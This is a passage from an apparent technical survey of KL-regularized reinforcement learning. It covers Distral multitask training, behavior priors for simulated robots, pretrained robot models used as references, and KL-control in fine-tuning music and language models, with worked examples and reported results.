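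The objective rises at every stage, but task 2's expected reward falls from 0.731 after the first tilt to 0.523 in the limit. The choice of action matters more in task 1, so the reference moves toward that task's better action. Teh and colleagues suggest separate coefficients for tasks with very different reward scales, though tuning these extra settings takes a lot of computation. The entropy bonus also limits the drop. With $\beta=\kappa=0.5$, the first round is the same, but the reference settles at 0.608 and task 2 keeps an expected reward of 0.686.

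When the reference is the best mixture, the average remaining penalty in a state is $\beta$ times the mutual information between task and action, which measures how well an observer could guess the task from the action. Distral therefore does not penalize behavior shared by all tasks, however far it is from uniform.

### Two columns

For neural networks, alternating can be slow, so Teh and colleagues also train all the policies together by gradient ascent. The formula for the task policy suggests an architecture for this. One network, or column, computes a score $h(a|s)$ for each action, and a separate column for each task computes an adjustment $f_i(a|s)$. The distilled policy is the softmax of $h$ alone, while the policy for task $i$ is

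$$\pi_i(a|s)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\,h(a|s)+\frac{f_i(a|s)}{\beta+\kappa}\Big).$$

In the limit of the example, the shared column gives log-odds of 0.909 for going forward. Task 1's column adds 2 and task 2's column subtracts 1, and these amounts equal the differences in reward.

Task policies with separate networks learn from each other only gradually, through the penalty, whereas in the two-column architecture anything the shared column learns changes every task policy immediately. The shared column receives reward gradients from all the tasks and a gradient that pulls the distilled policy toward the average of the task policies. Transfer can come too early, before a task policy has explored enough on its own.

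### When the penalty vanishes

Now suppose there is only one task and no entropy bonus, and the reference can represent any policy. The best fit to a single policy is a copy of it, so the KL divergence is zero and the objective is just expected reward. No term in the objective keeps the policy random, so it becomes greedy.

The learner that Rawlik and colleagues studied gets there by using each new policy as the next reference. For a single decision, every round adds another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds

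$$\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for the original reference with the coefficient $\beta/k$. For the three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, two rounds at $\beta=1$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.5$:

| Rounds | Probability of reply C | Expected reward | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
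| 2 | 0.888 | 2.745 | 0.490 | 2.367 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 2.970 | 0.075 | 2.893 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 3.000 | 0.001 | 2.993 |

By the fifth round the measured penalty is almost zero, although the policy is nearly as far from the original reference as it can get. A small KL is therefore evidence that a policy has stayed close to where it started only if the reference has stayed fixed.

The result also holds for tasks with many steps and random outcomes. By the soft Bellman equations, $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)=Q-V$ at every step, where $Q$ and $V$ come from the first round. Summed over a run, the soft values of successive states cancel on average, which leaves

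$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_1(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

Replacing $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$ in the penalty adds the total reward to the objective a second time, minus a constant. After $k$ rounds, the policy maximizes $k$ times the total reward minus the original penalty.

An entropy bonus prevents the collapse. With one task and $\kappa>0$, the alternation converges to a policy proportional to $e^{Q/\kappa}$. This limit does not depend on $\beta$ or the initial reference, because each round raises the previous reference to the power $\alpha<1$, so the initial reference's influence decays to zero.

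Training on more than one task does not always prevent the collapse. Teh and colleagues describe a case in which the learner solves an easy task before it finds any reward in the others. Suppose going forward gives a reward of 1 in the easy task, and the learner has not yet found any reward in a second task. At $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0$, the second task's policy copies the reference because no reward favors a different policy. The reference moves toward always going forward, so the second policy stops trying the other action. At $\beta=\kappa=0.5$, the second policy still tries that action 39% of the time.

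### A fixed prior and a moving trust region

Trust-region methods, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO), move the reference by design, because they measure each update from the previous policy. Teh and colleagues call the one-task case of Distral equivalent to these methods. The equivalence is loose, since TRPO limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it and takes approximate gradient steps, but in both cases the reference moves with the policy and the final policy is greedy.

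Tirumala and colleagues put relative entropy policy search (REPS) and maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO) in the same family of methods, which optimize the reference along with the policy. If a method sets a hard limit on the KL in each round, the coefficient varies between rounds. For a single decision, the exponent after $k$ rounds is then $r\,(1/\beta_1+\dots+1/\beta_k)$, and the policy still becomes greedy if this sum grows without bound.

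The effect of $\beta$ depends on whether the reference is fixed or moving. With a fixed prior, $\beta$ determines the final policy, so doubling it keeps the policy permanently closer to the prior. Doubling $\beta$ with a moving reference instead doubles the number of rounds the learner needs to reach the same policy. The same distinction applies to language models when training anchors the penalty to a recent copy of the model.

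Distral's reference also changes during training, but all the tasks share it, and it does not receive the task's identity as input. The penalty can therefore vanish where the task policies agree and remain where they differ. If the reference did receive the task's identity, it could copy each policy exactly, and the penalty would vanish everywhere. The reference's inputs are thus a design choice, which later work on behavior priors extends to other parts of the state.

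### Grid world and DeepMind Lab

Teh and colleagues first tested the alternation on a grid of two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task had a different goal location. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and walking into a wall a penalty of 0.5. They used the KL penalty alone, with $\beta=0.2$ in the common notation. As a baseline for Distral, they trained on each task separately with soft Q-learning, which solves the soft Bellman equations from experience.

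Distral learned faster and more stably, and reached better policies. In the corridor, the distilled policy kept the robot moving in the direction it was already going, which was possible because the state included the previous action. When fitting the reference, Teh and colleagues added one imaginary observation of every action in every state, so that no action had probability zero. Otherwise, an action that had not been tried in any task could have become impossible in all of them.

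The larger experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person, three-dimensional environments. The baselines used A3C, a standard actor-critic algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward.

| Algorithm | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | No | Yes | Separate for each task |
| A3C multitask | No | Yes | One for all tasks |
| A3C 2col | No | Yes | Shared column plus one per task |
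| KL 1col | Yes | No | Separate for each task, plus the distilled policy |
| KL+ent 1col | Yes | Yes | Separate for each task, plus the distilled policy |
| KL 2col | Yes | No | Shared column plus one per task |
| KL+ent 2col | Yes | Yes | Shared column plus one per task |

Each algorithm had 36 runs, four for each combination of three regularization strengths and three learning rates. The learning curves show only the best combination for each algorithm, but the paper also plots the final scores of all 36 runs. The regularization was weak, with $\beta+\kappa$ between 0.0003 and 0.003. The variants with both terms split this sum equally between the two.

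In the first set of tasks, the agent had to repeatedly find a goal object in one of eight mazes, each with a fixed layout. All four Distral algorithms learned faster and ended with higher scores than all three baselines. The multitask A3C agents did well in some runs, but in others they failed to learn or got worse after a good start. A3C 2col has the same architecture as the two-column Distral agents, so the architecture alone cannot explain Distral's advantage. The Distral variants without an entropy bonus learned faster but finished with lower scores, probably because they stopped exploring too soon. But they produced better distilled policies, because the bonus lets the task policies drift further from the shared one.

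The second set had four navigation tasks on maps that changed every episode. The tasks included carrying objects back to the starting point and finding a way around doors that opened and closed at random. Distral again did better and was more stable, and its two-column versions did best.

On eight laser-tag levels, where the agent had to tag computer-controlled opponents, Distral did not significantly beat A3C agents trained separately on each level. It clearly beat multitask A3C, and its one-column versions did better than its two-column ones. These levels differed more than the mazes did in their maps, opponents and required skills, so there was less behavior to share.

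The agents in all these experiments chose from a small set of discrete actions, so the results are no evidence about continuous motor control. The experiments also did not include a fixed, non-uniform reference policy, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from learning the reference during training.

### Later tests and changes

In *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017) adapted Distral to continuous control of simulated robots. They divided the starting states of a single task into four groups and treated each group as a task for Distral. Their own method, DnC, penalizes the four policies for differing from one another instead of from a central policy. Every 50 or 100 iterations, it also distills them into one global policy and restarts all four from it. The table gives the average return of the global policy over five runs.

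| Method | Picking | Lobbing | Catching | Ant | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.5 | 23.5 | 6.6 | 23.7 | 564 |
| Distral | 23.0 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 137.5 | 616 |
| Restarts without a penalty | 16.9 | 32.3 | 40.2 | 138.8 | 1087 |
| Distral's objective with restarts | 37.2 | 31.8 | 46.6 | 138.6 | 1018 |
| DnC | 55.3 | 41.3 | 48.9 | 146.3 | 1138 |

Distral beat TRPO on all five tasks, but restarts without any penalty did at least as well as Distral on four of them. Adding restarts to Distral's objective raised its average on every task, though only slightly on lobbing and the ant task. In catching, Distral learned an awkward grip from which the ball soon fell, and it could not escape this local optimum without restarts. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to Distral because it measures the global policy, whereas Distral is mainly meant to produce good task policies.

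In *Multitask Soft Option Learning*, Igl, Gambardella and colleagues (2019) tested how quickly a learned reference helped with new tasks. They gave Distral the previous action as an extra input and found that it did well only where that action was informative. In a taxi game where the agent moves north, south, east or west, the last move is a good guide to where the agent is heading, and Distral did well. When the agent instead had to turn and drive forward, the last action was a poor guide to its destination, and Distral did much worse. Distral also learned slowly in a game with two marked locations, only one of which gave a reward, though it caught up after much longer training. Igl and colleagues kept the shared reference but divided it into several learned skills, each of which can run for many steps.

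Two other comparisons favored newer methods over Distral. In *Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the new method learned at least as fast as Distral on nine versions of a cart-and-pole task. *Knowledge Flow* (2019) reports better results than Distral on Atari games, but its method started with trained teachers for two of the three games, while Distral learned all three without them. The paper also says that Distral cannot reduce the influence of other tasks when they are very different. This is true if Distral's coefficients are fixed, but Teh and colleagues also proposed adjusting them during training.

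Le and Ta (2023), in *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*, dropped the shared policy and instead rewarded each agent for visiting states and taking actions close to those in another task's run. In a grid world where every task begins with the same long corridor, both their method and Distral did much better than separate training. In a maze whose goals lay in different directions, all three performed about equally, the same pattern as in DeepMind Lab.

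*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) keeps the distilled reference but computes the penalty from a periodically refreshed copy, so the target does not shift at every update. Tirumala and colleagues do the same and report that it made learning more stable.

Some recent work uses only one part of Distral's scheme. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) distills single-task policies into one policy for robot manipulation. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) applies the exponential tilt to the choice of training tasks. It starts from a reference distribution over tasks and shifts probability toward higher-scoring tasks, up to a hard limit on KL. The derivation is the same one that REPS and MPO use for policies.

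*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) trains two policies on the same task, one to reach a goal and one to avoid collisions, and makes each the reference for the other. Early in training, both can become overconfident in poor actions, and each then discourages the other from trying alternatives. To counter this, Wang and Uchibe mix a uniform policy into each reference, much as Teh and colleagues added imaginary observations. With four actions and a uniform share of 0.3, for example, no reference probability can fall below 0.075.

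In a grid world, the agent without this correction took shortcuts and learned too little about collisions. In simulated robot navigation, the corrected method learned slightly more slowly at first than an earlier method with uniform references, but its collision rates were more stable. Wang and Uchibe tuned the corrected method for these experiments but took the earlier method's settings from previous work, which may account for part of the difference.

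## Behavior priors for simulated bodies and robots

Distral withholds the task's identity from its reference policy. For a simulated body, a designer can withhold much more. A four-legged robot needs its target's location, but its leg movements depend mostly on the current position of its joints. If the reference receives only proprioception (joint positions, velocities and other readings from the body itself), it cannot encode the goal, and the most useful thing it can learn is a gait. Galashov and colleagues call this restriction information asymmetry, and Tirumala and colleagues call the resulting reference a behavior prior.

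### A price for hidden information

Let $d$ be the information that the reference receives and $g$ the information hidden from it. The task policy $\pi(a|g,d)$ uses both. In the policy's own runs, $g$ accompanies $d$ with some frequency $p(g|d)$, which gives an average policy

$$\bar\pi(a|d)=\sum_g p(g|d)\,\pi(a|g,d).$$

This is Distral's mixture with hidden information in place of the task. To see why it is the best restricted reference, multiply and divide by $\bar\pi$ inside the logarithm of the average penalty:

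$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a|g,d)}{\pi_0(a|d)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a|g,d)}{\bar\pi(a|d)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\bar\pi(a|d)}{\pi_0(a|d)}\Big].$$

The last term is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_0)$, which is zero when $\pi_0=\bar\pi$ and positive otherwise. The term before it does not depend on the reference. It is the conditional mutual information $I(g;a|d)$, which measures how much the action reveals about $g$ to an observer who already knows $d$. So the average KL to the best restricted reference equals this mutual information, and any other reference increases it by the last term. Both papers state the result as an inequality because a trained reference rarely matches $\bar\pi$ exactly.

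The coefficient $\beta$ is therefore the penalty per nat of hidden information used in choosing actions. Suppose a robot's goal is equally likely to be on its left or its right. In mid-stride the robot steps forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise pauses, wherever the goal is. At a junction it turns toward the goal with probability 0.95. The best restricted reference matches the policy exactly in mid-stride, so walking incurs no penalty. At the junction this reference turns each way with probability 0.5, and the policy's KL from it is 0.495 nats. That is also the total for a walk of 19 strides and one turn. From a reference that chooses uniformly between the two actions at each step, the total would be 7.49 nats, nearly all of it from walking.

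The policy should use the goal only where doing so increases reward enough to outweigh the KL penalty. Turning correctly with probability 0.95 is optimal if the correct turn is worth $\beta\log19\approx2.94\beta$ more than the wrong one. If the difference is smaller, the best policy depends less on the goal. Galashov and colleagues connect this trade-off to bounded rationality, the idea in cognitive science that processing information takes effort, so people fall back on habits.

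The designer can choose how much $d$ contains. If $d$ is empty, the reference is one fixed distribution over actions. If $d$ contains everything, the reference can copy the policy, as in Distral with a single task.

### Training the critic, the policy and the prior

Tirumala and colleagues train three networks at once: the task policy, the prior, and a critic that estimates $Q$. In their default setup, 32 processes run the current policy in simulation and store the experience in a replay buffer. A single learner draws batches of 512 ten-step sequences from the buffer and uses them to update all three networks.

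The critic learns from the rewards in a sequence plus an estimate of what follows. For each later state, this estimate is

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|d)\big),$$

where $x$ is the full history and $d$ the part of it that the prior receives. Future penalties thus lower the value of actions that lead to them. The penalty at the current step enters the policy's update instead, because $Q$ takes the current action as given.

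The stored actions came from older policies, so the learner also corrects for the mismatch using Retrace. This method multiplies later prediction errors by the ratio of the current policy's action probability to the older policy's, capped at 1. If the current policy would be unlikely to take a stored action, the prediction errors after that action have little influence on the update.

The learner updates the policy to maximize $Q$ minus the KL penalty, plus a small entropy bonus. It writes each action as a mean plus scaled random noise and follows the gradient of $Q$ through the action. It then updates the prior by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ on the same stored states, with the hidden inputs removed. Older policies visited these states, so the prior only approximates the average $\bar\pi$ for the current policy.

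The critic's estimates and the policy's penalty use target networks, which are copies of the networks that the learner refreshes every 100 updates by default.

### An ant, a box and two targets

The clearest test of what to hide is a task for a simulated ant, a four-legged body with eight actuators. The ant has to push a box to one target and walk to another. It receives a reward of 10 for each part and a bonus of 50 for completing both. Episodes last at most 400 steps, and the positions of the ant, the box and the targets change every episode. Many policies learn to walk to their target but never discover the reward for moving the box.

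Tirumala and colleagues compared priors with different inputs, using five random seeds and the best settings for each. The policy learned fastest with the prior that received proprioception and the box's position. A prior with all the policy's information did worse than those with only part of it.

To find out what the priors had learned, they ran them without the task policies:

| Input to the prior | Behavior of the prior on its own |
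|---|---|
| Proprioception | The ant wanders in no particular direction |
| Proprioception and box position | The ant goes to the box and pushes it around |
| Proprioception and target positions | The ant walks toward the targets |

A prior that pushes the box keeps the policy near behavior it would otherwise fail to discover. The same prior would hurt performance in a task that penalized touching the box, so the best inputs for the prior depend on what the tasks have in common. In tasks that involved only walking, giving the prior only proprioception tended to work best.

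The penalty can also be used to see when the hidden information matters. In one task, a humanoid walks to a target, and a new target appears nearby once it has spent enough time there. The prior receives only proprioception, and on its own it walks forward with occasional sharp turns. In the run that Tirumala and colleagues plot, the KL is low while the humanoid walks, spikes when the target changes, and falls again as the humanoid settles into the new direction. Galashov and colleagues found the same pattern with a four-legged body. We would expect this pattern from the mutual-information identity, although the identity concerns averages and a single run can only illustrate it.

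To test whether the restriction itself speeds up learning or any KL penalty would, Galashov and colleagues compared several penalties on a task in which a four-legged body must reach a moving target. A penalty toward an older copy of the policy beat ordinary entropy regularization, but a penalty toward the restricted reference did better still.

The learned reference helped most when rewards were rare and the body was complex, and made little or no difference when rewards were frequent or the body was simple. Galashov and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards already guide the learner well enough, and that a simple body has little reusable structure. Tirumala and colleagues report a benefit in every task they used to compare inputs, but they had chosen tasks with sparse rewards.

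A reference with no inputs can also help. Galashov and colleagues gave an agent 648 possible actions in the 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, where designers normally provide a much smaller set by hand. A learned reference that ignored the state beat a uniform one. Actions sampled from it moved the agent forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. It also favored right turns, which may help an agent explore a maze by following a wall. Learning the reference brought no gain with the smaller set of actions, which already favored forward movement.

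### Memory

Limiting a prior's memory restricts it, as hiding inputs does. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, stays there for a whole episode, and the robot always turns toward it at ten junctions that look the same. A reference without memory can do no better than give each direction probability 1/2 at every junction, so the total KL is $10\log2\approx6.93$ nats. A reference with memory can predict the other nine turns from the first, which reduces the total to $\log2\approx0.69$ nats.

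If the goal is fixed for the episode and does not affect the dynamics, and the reference policy has access to the full history but not the goal, the undiscounted KL penalties add up to the information that the whole episode reveals about the goal. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information. With three equally likely goals, the total is at most $\log3\approx1.10$ nats.

Tirumala and colleagues tested the effect of memory in priors with a point that moves among four targets. In training, the next target depended on the previous two, and some sequences were much more common than others. The policy was given the next target, but the prior was not. One prior used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no memory, and another used an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step. In the transfer task, the agent had to visit four targets in a fixed order, for a reward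 of 10 each and a bonus of 50.

Before any training on the new task, the LSTM prior had an average return of 82.0 and the MLP prior 33.9. The MLP prior moved from target to target but chose the next one more or less at random. Both priors sped up learning, the LSTM prior more than the MLP prior. The test favored memory because the rewarded sequence was likely under the training pattern.

### A prior with two levels

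Most of these priors choose actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. This fits poorly when the right action depends on something hidden from the prior. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the policy steers to about $+1$ for the goal on the right and about $-1$ for the goal on the left, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaged over the goals, the policy has two peaks. The best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 1 and is centered at 0, where the policy rarely steers. For either goal, the policy's KL divergence from this Gaussian is 2.31 nats. Only 0.69 nats of this is mutual information between the goal and the action. The other 1.61 nats come from the Gaussian's poor fit to the average policy.

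Tirumala and colleagues address this with a latent variable $z$, a vector that serves as an abstract command. The policy's higher level samples $z$ from $\pi^H(z|x)$, and its lower level samples motor commands from $\pi^L(a|z,x)$. The prior has the same two levels. If the prior draws $z$ from a Gaussian centered at 0, and the lower level steers right for positive $z$ and left for negative $z$, the prior produces both peaks. A policy that draws $z$ only from the positive half of that Gaussian has a KL of $\log 2$ from the prior, none of which comes from misfit.

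The KL between the two action distributions is now hard to compute, because each is an average over all values of $z$. But the KL between the joint distributions of $z$ and $a$ is easy to split, in either order:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{z,a}=\mathrm{KL}_a+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}_{z|a}\big]=\mathrm{KL}_z+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^H}\big[\mathrm{KL}_{a|z}\big].$$

Every term is nonnegative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(a|x)\big)\le\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^H(z|x)\,\|\,\pi_0^H(z|x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^H}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^L(a|z,x)\,\|\,\pi_0^L(a|z,x)\big)\Big].$$

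The learner uses the right-hand side as its penalty. This penalty never understates the true KL, but it can overstate it, for instance when two commands produce the same movement. If the policy and the prior share the lower level, the last term is zero and only the choice of command is penalized. Hiding the goal from the shared lower level then forces it to learn general skills, while the higher level uses the goal to choose among them.

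In a task where the ant pushes one box to one target, the average KL between policy and prior was 2.64 with the two-level prior and 11.35 with a single Gaussian, over five seeds and 100 episodes. Tirumala and colleagues take this as a sign that the two-level prior fits better. The KL figures alone would not be enough to show this, because a policy that depends less on the goal would also have a lower KL. However, a plot of one action dimension supports their interpretation, since the policy's actions had several peaks across different goals and the single Gaussian was spread over all of them.

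To test transfer, Tirumala and colleagues kept the trained prior fixed while learning a new task. Two-level priors clearly sped up learning when the number of targets rose from one to three, and also when the task changed from delivering two boxes to bringing them together. Part of this advantage comes from reusing the lower level directly instead of learning it again through the penalty. The single-Gaussian prior slowed learning on the task of bringing boxes together. Some of the priors came from training runs that went badly, and leaving those out improved the results.

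Several other results went against the two-level design:

- A prior in which each command partly carried over from the previous one did worse than a prior with independent commands.
- A shared lower level limited the ant when it had to jump over gaps, because walking skills suffice only for small gaps. A separate lower level, which could depart from the prior at a cost, learned to jump gaps of every length.
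- When the ant's body replaced the moving point in the target-sequence task, two levels brought no advantage over one.
- Training could be unstable when the higher level of the prior was itself a learned network.

A prior that fits its training tasks too closely can also transfer badly. In a toy problem with four tasks on a plane, a mixture of Gaussians matched the four solutions almost perfectly, while a single round Gaussian covered them loosely. On a new task whose solution was away from the other four, the single Gaussian did better after ten updates because it covered a wider area.

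### Priors fitted to recorded movement

A prior learned alongside the task policies needs no recordings, but it can only summarize what those policies already do, which is very little at the start of training. Nothing makes the resulting gait look natural, either. Fitting the prior to existing movement data before training the task policies avoids both problems.

*Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control* (2018) fits a two-level model to controllers that each reproduce a clip of human motion. An encoder compresses the movement into commands, and a decoder turns commands and body readings into actions. For a new task, the learner keeps the decoder and trains only a new higher level to issue commands. This worked on tasks with sparse rewards, and the movement looked fairly human without any further constraint. However, the work covered only movements that did not involve objects,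 and it required the full set of behaviors in advance.

SPiRL (2020) learns from logged robot behavior and needs no task labels. It compresses short action sequences into skill vectors and learns a skill prior, which is the distribution of skills in the data for each state. A policy for a new task then chooses skills and incurs a KL penalty for departing from the skill prior. This is the two-level penalty with a shared lower level, except that SPiRL learns the reference from logged data before the new task begins. The reference can be unreliable in states that the data don't cover.

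Adversarial motion priors have a similar name and purpose, but they use a discriminator instead of a KL penalty toward a reference policy. The discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish short movements in a motion dataset from those the policy produces. The policy receives a style reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded motion, and the learner maximizes a weighted sum of style reward and task reward.

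The discriminator compares successive body states, so the dataset can consist of motion capture with no record of the motor commands, whereas a KL penalty requires a policy that assigns probabilities to actions. The style reward also changes as the discriminator learns, so the tilted distribution does not describe the result. Because the discriminator scores states, the environment's dynamics do not cancel as they do in the KL between two policies. A simulated body that cannot reproduce a recorded movement therefore gets a lower style reward, even if its motor commands are as good as the body allows.

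### Pretrained robot models as references

Current work on robots often starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. After training on demonstrations, it can serve as the reference for reinforcement learning, much as a pretrained language model does. The reference receives the instruction too, so the goal is no longer hidden from it. The reference stays fixed, so it cannot become a copy of the new policy.

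*VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot policy and a learned simulator together on tasks with frequent contact and soft objects, interprets its policy update as an approximate form of KL-regularized learning. The target policy is

$$\pi^*(a|o)\propto\pi_0(a|o)\,e^{A(o,a)/\beta},$$

where $o$ is the robot's observation and the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the reference's average, if the reference policy takes over afterwards. This is the tilted distribution for one decision. It generally differs from the solution of the soft Bellman equations, which assume optimal behavior in later steps as well. To fit the target, the learner imitates recorded actions with weights $e^{A/\beta}$. If the advantage is an accurate average over outcomes, these weights do not favor lucky outcomes in the way that weighting whole runs does.

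Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explicit KL penalty. The policy and the reference both started from a version of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, that had already trained on a small set of demonstrations. The reference was trained further on 2,000 demonstrations, then frozen. The policy, with a small set of adjustable weights, learned by PPO in simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives success rates in familiar scenes and in 15 altered environments, which changed what the robot saw, the instruction or the conditions under which it acted.

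| Method | Simulation steps | Familiar scenes | Altered, average | Altered, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference | None | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| PPO started from the reference | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| PPO with imitation of demonstrations | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
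| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

With the penalty, PPO matched the average results of a run twice as long. Starting training from the reference policy without the penalty helped much less, and the robot performed poorly where the conditions for acting had changed. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that weights fitted closely to the demonstrations are harder to adapt.

The penalty differs from the standard one in two ways. It is the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, with the reference as the first argument, and its coefficient changes during training. The coefficient is 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps, then falls linearly to zero by step 300,000 and stays there. The last 700,000 steps are therefore plain PPO, so the reference affects the course of training but does not define the final optimum.

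While it is active, the forward divergence also has a different optimum. For a single decision it is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\lambda-r(a)},$$

for every option the reference can take, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Low-reward options lose probability much more slowly than under an exponential. For the three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, reply A keeps a probability of 0.023 at $\beta=0.1$, compared with about $10^{-12}$ under the usual penalty. In practice the direction may matter less than this suggests, since Galashov and colleagues found no significant difference when they reversed it for the four-legged body.

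The evidence for the exact schedule is weak, since most configurations had two training seeds and some only one. Keeping the coefficient at 0.6 throughout gave success rates of 0.86 and 0.75, compared with 0.93 and 0.77 when it fell to zero. With an initial coefficient of 0.1, the rates were 0.68 and 0.52, worse than PPO with no penalty. It is hard to see why a weak penalty for departing from a competent reference policy would hurt performance when a strong one helps, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern.

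Practice time is scarcer on real robots than in simulation. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) freeze a large model and train a small policy to modify the actions it proposes. The robots practiced inserting screws, zip ties, chargers and Ethernet plugs, using 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per experiment. A person labeled each attempt as a success or failure. The training penalty is $\beta\|a-\tilde a\|^2$, which is $\beta$ times the squared distance between the small policy's action $a$ and the large model's proposal $\tilde a$.

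This squared-distance penalty is close to a KL penalty. The small policy is Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, so up to a constant the expected squared distance equals $2\sigma^2$ times the KL divergence from a Gaussian with the same variance centered on the proposal. The reference is therefore built from a single sampled proposal instead of the large model's whole distribution. If the large model sometimes proposes going left and sometimes right, a small policy that did not know the proposal would be pulled toward the useless middle. Xu and colleagues avoid this by giving the small policy the proposal as an input. They blank it out at random during training so the policy does not just copy it.

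On the hardest part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Removing the penalty hurt performance on the Ethernet task more than any other single change tested, because the small policy then had to search the full space of actions guided only by the critic. A constraint can also be too tight: DSRL, which only selects among movements the large model can already generate, reached a similar success rate but gained much less speed. With the softer penalty, half of the robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When a first attempt failed, the robot pressed on the plug and wiggled it into place, which no demonstration had shown.

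## Language-model fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Researchers used pretrained models as reference policies for music and text years before they did so for robots. The early work borrowed its methods from linearly solvable control, and Todorov's formulas apply to language models almost unchanged. With these formulas, fine-tuning can also be interpreted as Bayesian inference, where the pretrained model is the prior, the reward is evidence, and training approximates the posterior.

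### From melodies to human preferences

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) treated a pretrained sequence model as the reference in a KL-control problem. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They then froze one copy as the reference and trained another with rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and subtracts the KL divergence, so $c$ is the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

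The pretrained network put 63% of its notes in excessively repeated runs, and after fine-tuning this share was close to zero. When a network was trained on the rules alone, its melodies no longer resembled the songs. The reference assigned that network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what they would get if all 38 possible actions were equally likely. The networks trained with the reference stayed closer to it, and in a listening test people preferred their melodies to those of the pretrained network.

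Two of the learning rules, Ψ-learning and G-learning, solve the same soft Bellman equations and differ only in whether the network's output includes $\log\pi_0$. With G-learning, 28.7% of notes were outside the key, compared with 0.6% with Ψ-learning. Because the two rules have the same optimum, this gap must come from training. Jaques and colleagues also discounted future reward by half at every note, so the melodies were not an exact test of the tilted distribution.

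*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied KL-control to chatbots. The chatbot learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges with people and could not try out new replies during training. Its reward combined signs of a good conversation, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long replies from the user. Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. On a seven-point scale, people rated its fluency at 2.36, compared with 3.24 and 3.73 for two versions with the penalty. Fine-tuning drew more positive reactions from users but did not raise quality ratings above those of the pretrained model.

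Jaques and colleagues added the person's actual reply to the text before estimating future reward. Their method therefore averages over replies and reweights only the chatbot's words, as the soft Bellman equations require.

Ziegler and colleagues replaced hand-written rewards with a reward model trained to predict which of four continuations human labelers would pick as the best. Labelers preferred the model fine-tuned with 5,000 of these comparisons to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description.

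"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task's definition, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The third reason is close to the Bayesian reading, since it assumes that the reference policy contains information that the reward leaves out.

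For an artificial sentiment reward, Ziegler and colleagues compared the trained policy with the exact optimum, which they estimated by weighting samples from the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million continuations, the trained policy was still well short of the optimum, but further training closed most of the gap. The estimate was impractical at large KL values because it needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, or 3,000 at 8 nats and nearly 500 million at 20.

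### A reward at the end and a penalty at every token

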